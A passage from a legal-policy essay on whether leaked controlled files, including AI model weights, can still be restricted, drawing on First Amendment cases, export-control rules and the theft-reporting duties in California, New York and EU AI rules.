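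Recipients who took part in the theft have much less protection. *Bartnicki* covers people who had no role in the interception, so it would not protect someone who paid the hacker or supplied a password. It is less clear whether a reporter who asks a source for documents has taken part. Asking is ordinary journalism, but a prosecutor may call it encouraging a crime. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him.

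Shawn Presser downloaded LLaMA through the link that Meta had sent to the leaker. A court could see him as a stranger who came across a leak, or as someone who used another person's access without permission.

### The government's case

The government can reply that export rules have a different purpose from the laws in these cases, because export rules restrict transfers to foreigners and do not suppress an idea or an embarrassing story. In a sworn statement that the Second Circuit quoted in *Stagg*, a State Department official said that arms controls have to cover information. Otherwise, the official said, foreign powers could get the designs and make the same weapons themselves, and limits on selling the weapons would have almost no practical effect.

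This is a strong argument for requiring an engineer to get a license before emailing a design to a foreign manufacturer. It is a weaker argument for restricting public speech, because nobody can publish a drawing only to Americans, so a rule against publishing it to foreigners also keeps it from Americans.

Courts often defer to the executive on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organizations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court let the government prohibit the teaching. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that either organization was about to attack the United States, so its burden was lighter than under Stewart's test.

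But Stagg, P.C. quoted a caveat from the same decision. The justices said they were not suggesting that the government could restrict independent speech, even if it could show that the speech benefited foreign terrorists. A person who publicly posts a leaked drawing is closer to an independent speaker than to a trainer working with a particular group.

The Second Circuit also deferred to the government in 2016, when it refused to suspend the licensing system for Stagg, P.C. It distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had authorized controls on arms information, so the restriction reflected the judgment of legislators as well as the executive. It also thought the trial judge could assume Stewart's test was met, because the firm would not show what it wanted to publish. If a speaker let the judge see the file, the government would have to argue about that file's actual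 dangers. In a similar case the same year, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused an injunction to Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the gun files. Neither court decided whether the licensing system was constitutional.

Republishing leaked information can also cause further harm, as the government argued using the example of an article in an obscure journal. The government would have to prove such harm for the particular publication. This would be fairly easy for a nerve-agent recipe that had gone unnoticed in a single library. For a file that thousands of people had already downloaded, the Supreme Court's remark in *Florida Star* about publicly available information would count against punishment. The extent of a leak can therefore matter under the Constitution even when it makes no difference under the regulations.

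### Knowledge and notices

The knowledge requirement in the State Department's 2015 proposal would protect unsuspecting readers, but not most journalists, who usually know when a document has leaked.

*Bartnicki* suggests that knowing about a leak is not enough to justify punishing someone for repeating it. *The Florida Star v. B. J. F*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, describes the question in *Bartnicki* as one about people who "knew or had reason to know" of the illegal interception. The Court protected them anyway. Requiring the speaker to know about the leak therefore makes the offense fairer but doesn't by itself make it constitutional.

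The government would have a better case if prosecutors had to prove not only that no official had approved the file's release, but also that the speaker knew it could help someone make a weapon. A court could then more easily treat the offense as a narrow law against assisting weapons production.

The State Department also plans to send people notices so that they know the information is restricted. No judge examines the file or the notice before reposting becomes an offense, so for the recipient the notice works much like a ban on publication.

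The Supreme Court rejected an informal system of this kind in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban the books, but distributors withdrew them, and the Court treated the system as an unconstitutional prior restraint.

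A threatening letter can still lead a publisher to take information down. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless Defense Distributed stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents by August 1. The company had taken the files off its website by July 31, according to the Third Circuit. The state legislature did not pass a specific law against distributing such files until November. In the meantime, the company mailed them to customers on USB drives, so the letter mainly changed how people got the files. The courts later dismissed the company's First Amendment claims without deciding whether the letter was a prior restraint.

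A State Department notice would have a firmer basis than the Rhode Island lists if it enforced a valid regulation and stated a fact about the file. The department could also add safeguards by letting the recipient challenge the notice in court immediately, accepting the burden of proving that the file is technical data and that nobody authorized its release, and letting the notice expire unless a judge upheld it within a few weeks. Without such safeguards, officials could silence a speaker just by sending a letter. To challenge the notice, the speaker would have to risk prosecution or bring a lawsuit like Stagg, P.C.'s, which began in 2015 and ended in 2020.

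### Whether weights are speech

All these protections apply only if the leaked file is speech. An engineering drawing plausibly counts as speech, since people write it and other people read it. The argument for model weights is weaker and depends largely on a few cases about computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, who sued over the State Department's encryption controls in the 1990s, won in the Ninth Circuit in 1999. As the Third Circuit explained, the majority found that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The majority took no position on object code, the form that computers run. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the opinion is not binding, though it has influenced other judges.

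The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court told the trial judge to apply only intermediate scrutiny. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit applied that test to DeCSS, the DVD program in the California trade-secret case. It accepted that the program was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

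Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases do not help people who share weights. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot learn what a model does by looking at billions of numbers. People share weights so that a computer can run them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, nearly every object would count as speech.

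Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who need the model to express themselves, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this will rarely matter, because most people use models online and never need the weights. The second exception is for someone who distributes weights to protest regulation, in which case courts would apply the more lenient test. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) add that nobody writes weights either, since an automated training process produces them. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude that releasing weights is conduct, not speech.

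The main reply comes from the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), who argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a language model's weights are data, not instructions. They encode a huge body of writing that the developers selected, and the Supreme Court has protected people who compile other people's speech. He points out that the music on a CD is speech even though nobody can read the marks on the disc by eye. He also argues that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC's, because their developers had made different editorial choices.

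The comparison between model weights and a CD is only partly convincing. A CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, but a model can produce endless text that nobody chose, including answers its developer tried to prevent. Paradis acknowledges that models transform their data far more than a recording does, but he sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter. If he is right, a third party who reposts stolen weights could claim much the same protection as a newspaper that prints a stolen document.

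No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida doubted that even a chatbot's answers are speech, because its makers had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the ruling is contrary to law and logic. The ruling came early in the case and concerned a model's output, so it is only indirect evidence of how judges will treat weights.

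The closest ruling is the Third Circuit's February 2026 decision, which rejected the idea that the First Amendment covers all code. People who claim its protection must show that their use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code expresses, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did or expressed, even after the trial judge invited it to add facts. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether any of the gun files were speech.

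Most sharing of weights would probably fail this test, because the recipients want to run the model. But whether the same file counts as speech could depend on who is using it and how. A researcher who sends weights to a colleague so the colleague can check a published result is using them somewhat as Bernstein's fellow cryptographers used source code.

The Supreme Court may change the test. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

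### A journalist, a researcher and a host

Suppose the thief in the invented example uploads unclassified missile data. A journalist, a researcher and a website operator each download it, and none of them helped the thief.

The journalist reports the theft, describes what the missile can do and quotes a few lines to show that the file is genuine. This is the safest of the three activities. The subject is of public concern, and under *Bartnicki* the journalist does not lose First Amendment protection by knowing about the theft. The article might contain no technical data at all if nobody could use it to design or build anything. The risk grows with each measurement the story does not need, because a court could follow the New Jersey reasoning and let the government prohibit those details but not the rest of the article.

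The researcher can study the file privately without speaking to anyone or exporting anything. If she publishes her findings, such as a weakness in the missile's guidance system, she has a strong claim to protection as a scientist. But a finding detailed enough to help someone build or repair the missile could itself be technical data. Sending the whole file to a foreign colleague is riskier. If the colleague works for an arms manufacturer, the transfer resembles the technical assistance for which Justice Department lawyers thought in 1981 that the government could require a license. The government's case is weaker if the colleague is an academic with no such connection.

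The researcher's legal position on sharing leaked AI files depends on whether the files are human-readable. Sharing parts of Claude Code's leaked source code to discuss its design looks a lot like speech, although copyright law may still forbid it. Sharing Claude's weights would probably receive less protection as speech, and a leak of the weights could do far more harm.

The website operator who distributes the complete file has the weakest claim. If the file contains weights, a court might find that it isn't speech, or apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold a ban, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS. If it contains missile drawings, the operator could compare the website with the newspapers that published the Pentagon Papers. The government would answer that voters needed the history in those papers to judge the war, but can judge a weapons program without every dimension of a missile.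 A court might well allow a penalty if the operator knew what the file was and kept distributing it while few other people had it. The government would have more trouble justifying a penalty after copies had spread around the world. In either case, a license requirement with no firm deadline or court review would be hard to defend.

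## Whether a leak should end the duties of developers and governments

As more people obtain a leaked controlled file, there is less reason to require a license to share it, but just as much reason to make the developer report the leak, limit the damage and protect its next model. The government must decide whether to keep enforcing a restriction that many people can ignore, and almost anything it does may confirm that the file is real.

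### Restrictions that bind only the law-abiding

Suppose a US company's design for a machine tool has been on a public website for a year, and every foreign manufacturer that wanted it has a copy. If the design is still controlled, the company may need a license to send it to a customer in India, and a university may need one to show it to a graduate student from China. The foreign manufacturers can keep using their copies, because US officials would struggle to detect or punish them. The restriction therefore burdens only the people who obey it. Some of those people might have done useful work with leaked information, such as checking a leaked AI model for flaws before criminals find them.

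This argument depends on how far the file has spread, and so on whether one more copy, held by someone willing to apply for a license, would make harm more likely. It would not in the case of the machine tool, but it might if twenty people have downloaded instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because the next reader could pass the instructions to someone capable of following them. The argument therefore supports ending control once the people most likely to misuse the information can easily get it, which may happen months after the leak or never.

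Officials can also lose credibility by keeping public facts secret, and they must weigh that risk before classifying new nuclear information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (the abbreviations stand for Restricted Data and two related categories) applies the same criteria when a senior official considers declassifying Restricted Data, so a widespread leak can count in favor of release. The rules also forbid officials to keep nuclear information secret to hide an administrative error or save an agency from embarrassment, as they may be tempted to do after a leak that the agency caused.

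But credibility is only one of seven criteria. It is plausible that staff handle real secrets less carefully when public facts carry the same markings, but the rules show only that officials worry about credibility.

### What people would do if leaks ended control

The main argument against ending control after a leak is that it would give people more reason to cause leaks. A spy who has already copied a design would benefit only if he also needed law-abiding companies to work with it. An activist who thinks everyone should have the design would get what she wanted. The threat of prison may deter the activist, but it is much less likely to deter a foreign government that steals a file and posts it.

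A careless company could also escape its licensing duties by failing to protect its own file. Most companies already have a stronger reason to be careful, since a leak can destroy a valuable trade secret. That reason is weaker for a supplier or a government agency that holds someone else's file. Penalizing carelessness directly would deal with this better than continued licensing, which also burdens a company whose supplier lost its file. But such a penalty would be awkward under the EAR, because Commerce can hardly punish a company for accidentally posting technology it could lawfully have posted on purpose.

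A company might stage a leak, blame a hacker and then export the file without a license, but under the EAR it would rarely need to stage one, because an owner can already publish most unclassified technology without a license. A staged leak would also give the technology to competitors, just as open publication would. Publication lifts export controls only on technology and software, so a machine-tool maker that leaked its own designs would still need any licenses that apply to exports of the machines.

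An AI developer has more to gain, because its product is software. A developer that had received a letter like Anthropic's could publish its weights and then probably sell online access to the model worldwide. Others could sell access too, but it could still compete on speed, price and support. But it could get the same result by publishing openly. Faking a theft would help only if the company wanted to avoid blame from officials or investors, and it would have to lie to investigators and trust everyone involved to keep quiet.

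The danger would grow if Commerce treated theft and deliberate publication differently. If publication required approval but theft ended control, a company that could not get approval would have a reason to fake a theft. If a stolen file stayed under control but publication needed no approval, the victim of a real theft could end control by posting the file itself, where more people would find it. Commerce would avoid both problems by treating a stolen file as published once anyone can download it.

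The ITAR give companies a stronger incentive to stage a leak. Under the Second Circuit's reading, a staged leak that reached a library or bookstore could end control of a design that the company could not lawfully publish, though the company would risk prosecution. DDTC's reading removes this incentive, but only by keeping the design controlled for everyone else too.

Commerce's rules can discourage caution even without a leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2016 answers that results a researcher leaves out of a publication because of security concerns become subject to the EAR. A biologist who withholds a dangerous step may therefore need a license to email it to a colleague abroad, but would not need one if the step had been published.

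### Duties that attach to people

Under a middle position, duties depend on each person's role in the leak rather than on whether the file is still controlled. The discloser remains liable for the theft, the breach of contract or the unlicensed export. The originator must still protect whatever is secret, report the leak and limit the damage. Innocent recipients may use and share the file.

Some rules already work roughly this way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* requires people with access to nuclear secrets to submit their own documents for review if they copy possibly classified material into them from the open literature. It places no such duty on people without access.

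DDTC and BIS encourage companies to report their own export violations, and may reduce the penalty for a company that does so promptly and fully. The ITAR also require anyone who knows that military data have gone to a proscribed country, such as China, to tell DDTC immediately.

Voluntary disclosure covers only some leaks because it depends on a violation. In the invented example, the company that mistakenly posts its military file has probably made an unlicensed export, which it can disclose. If a thief takes the file, the company may not have violated anything. If the company mistakenly posts a dual-use file, it has probably taken the file outside the EAR and may again have no violation to report. A government that wants to hear about every serious leak needs a reporting duty that does not depend on fault.

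It is hard to decide which recipients are innocent. The knowledge test in the State Department's 2015 proposal could work for an obscure leak. After a famous one, almost every recipient knows the release was unauthorized, so the test would restrict nearly everyone, much as controlling the file itself would. It would be better to exempt everyone who took no part in the leak and to punish people who knowingly use the file for a specific harmful purpose, such as helping a foreign weapons program. The EAR's limits on what Americans may do for such programs already work somewhat like this.

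The company that created the file may complain that it still has duties while its competitors use the file freely. The complaint is fair if the company needs a license to export the same file that its competitors can download. It is much weaker when only the company can perform the duty. Usually only the company, and perhaps the thief, knows what was taken, how the thief got in and what is still missing.

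Under the middle position, a thief can end the licensing requirement by posting a file, even when the thief is a foreign government that the courts cannot punish.

### Reporting stolen weights

Three sets of AI rules place duties on developers after a theft of weights: *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. California and New York can enforce their rules as law, although New York's amended version takes effect only on January 1, 2027. The EU code is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

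| Rules | When must a developer report stolen weights? | Deadline | Which weights must it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | "Unreleased" weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | When the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe this has happened | "Unreleased" weights |
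| EU code | When the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, even without injuries | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of it | Weights that are neither publicly downloadable nor securely deleted |

Both American laws count "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". They cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that reaches the same capability with less computation has no duty to report.

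Read literally, both laws count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. If a thief posts a model's weights, the developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to an injury. Even then, the developer may never have to report it, because it may not learn that an attacker used its model. Both laws set a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that deadline does not help the first person injured.

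New York originally planned a broader duty. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier version of the act that covered the compromise or release of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The law firm Alston & Bird also listed unauthorized disclosure of weights among the events developers would have had to report. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature brought it into line with California's law.

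The change spares developers from judging whether a theft has made a disaster more likely, but it delays the report until after the first injury. A duty to report any theft of a frontier model's complete weights would be clearer than either version, since the developer would only have to establish what the thief had copied. Such thefts should also be rare enough that reports would not overwhelm an agency.

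Congress could create this duty for both California and New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. But both states let their agencies accept a federal reporting rule equivalent to or stricter than their own.

The EU code comes closest to covering every serious theft. It counts exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or the model itself. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to stay silent.

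The wording still leaves some doubt about whether the five-day deadline covers ordinary theft of a model. The deadline applies when the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, but a stolen model usually didn't cause the break-in. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the duty in the AI Act itself, raises a similar doubt because it concerns serious incidents caused by a model's development or use. The code's reference to unauthorized actors, however, suggests that the deadline was meant to cover ordinary theft.

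### When the duty to protect weights ends

Under the European Commission's code, a company must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The sentence does not specify who makes them available, so a thief's upload could end the duty just when the company has failed to perform it. This gap has limited consequences, because guarding one copy of public weights achieves little, and the company must still report the breach and protect its more capable models.

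The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can download. If stolen weights count as downloadable, one theft could free other companies from protecting their weaker models, much as it could free those models from the 2025 export rule. That would be a mistake if a model weaker overall were better at something dangerous, such as designing viruses. The Commission could avoid this mistake by limiting the exemption to models that add no serious danger beyond what is public.

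The American laws require large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow practices for protecting "unreleased" weights. The word more naturally refers to the developer's decision to release a model than to a thief's upload. On that reading, the developer must keep following its security practices even for weights that others are already sharing.

### What a developer can still do

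A developer whose weights have leaked can still do several useful things:

- It can report what happened. Under the EU code, the first report covers the events that led to the incident, the developer's response and what it recommends that authorities do. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
- It can warn likely victims about what the stolen model can do. Companies that sign the code already have to compare the model's risks with its safeguards in place and its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities. That comparison is a good starting point for estimating the danger from a stolen copy.
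- It can ask websites to remove copies, which may delay some users.
- It can help defenders. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and tell the people who maintain them.
- It can find out how the thief got in and protect its next model, which will probably be more capable and therefore more dangerous in a thief's hands.

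Under the European Commission's code, companies are to withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its risks are unacceptable, but a developer can patch or withdraw only the version it controls, not the leaked copies. If it closed its own service, ordinary customers would lose a model with safeguards, while thieves would still have copies from which they can remove the safeguards. Closing the service would make sense only if the service added a danger of its own, for example by giving users far more computing power than they could get elsewhere.

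The developer also cannot see how people use the copies. It can find misuse of a hosted model in its own records, but after a leak it has to rely on sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, which companies should review under the code. The law should not require information that the developer cannot get. Under the code, companies have to report only what they know, and an incident counts as resolved once they have taken corrective measures, including repairing the harm "if possible". Reporting can therefore end while copies are still spreading.

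New York's law divides responsibility in a similar way. A large developer may argue that someone else, such as the thief, was responsible for an injury, but that would not excuse a failure to report a covered incident or to follow the developer's own safety framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of those duties and up to $3 million for each later one. This is fair, because a developer controls its security and its reports but not what strangers do with stolen weights.

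### What a government should do

A government can formally release the information by declassifying it or confirming that export control has ended. This frees law-abiding people from the restriction and lets officials discuss the file and correct errors. It may also encourage other leakers, and it confirms that the file is real, though that matters little for complete model weights. Release is especially appropriate after an agency's mistake, since a company should not need a license to export its own file after the government has given it to the company's foreign competitors.

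Release can be slow. Anyone may propose that the Energy Department declassify nuclear information, but the Code of Federal Regulations sets no deadline for answering the public. People with access who challenge a classification should receive a first response within 60 days, and can appeal if they have received no answer after 180 days. Governments could avoid long delays by requiring officials to review the status of information within a few months of any major leak.

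Another option is to keep silent, which suits information that readers cannot test for themselves. But people who want to use the file lawfully then have to guess whether they are allowed to, and experts with access cannot tell the public that a frightening document is false.

Officials can instead send notices to the websites that host the file, a power the State Department claimed in 2015. Notices work best in the first hours, but like takedown requests, they confirm that the file matters and may lead cautious hosts to remove lawful material too. Notices must also be based on a valid restriction. If a file is already published under the EAR, BIS can ask a host to remove it but has no export rule to enforce. Pressuring the host to comply would raise the same constitutional problem as the Rhode Island commission's letters to book distributors.

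The last option is a specific rule that keeps controls on one file or a narrow class of files, as Commerce has done for some encryption software and gun files. Such a rule would give everyone the same notice, and people could challenge it in court. But it would also reveal which file the government fears most and restrict researchers who want to build defenses, and courts might strike it down under the First Amendment.

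A rule of this kind should apply only to future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security already takes this approach when a researcher decides to withhold results, since that decision does not create a license requirement for past exports. The rule should also expire unless officials can show that it still keeps the file from someone likely to misuse it. They might show this for a file that could help a small group kill many people, if few such groups had found it. They would struggle to show it for a commercial model whose main danger was its use by foreign competitors, who would probably have been among the first to download it.
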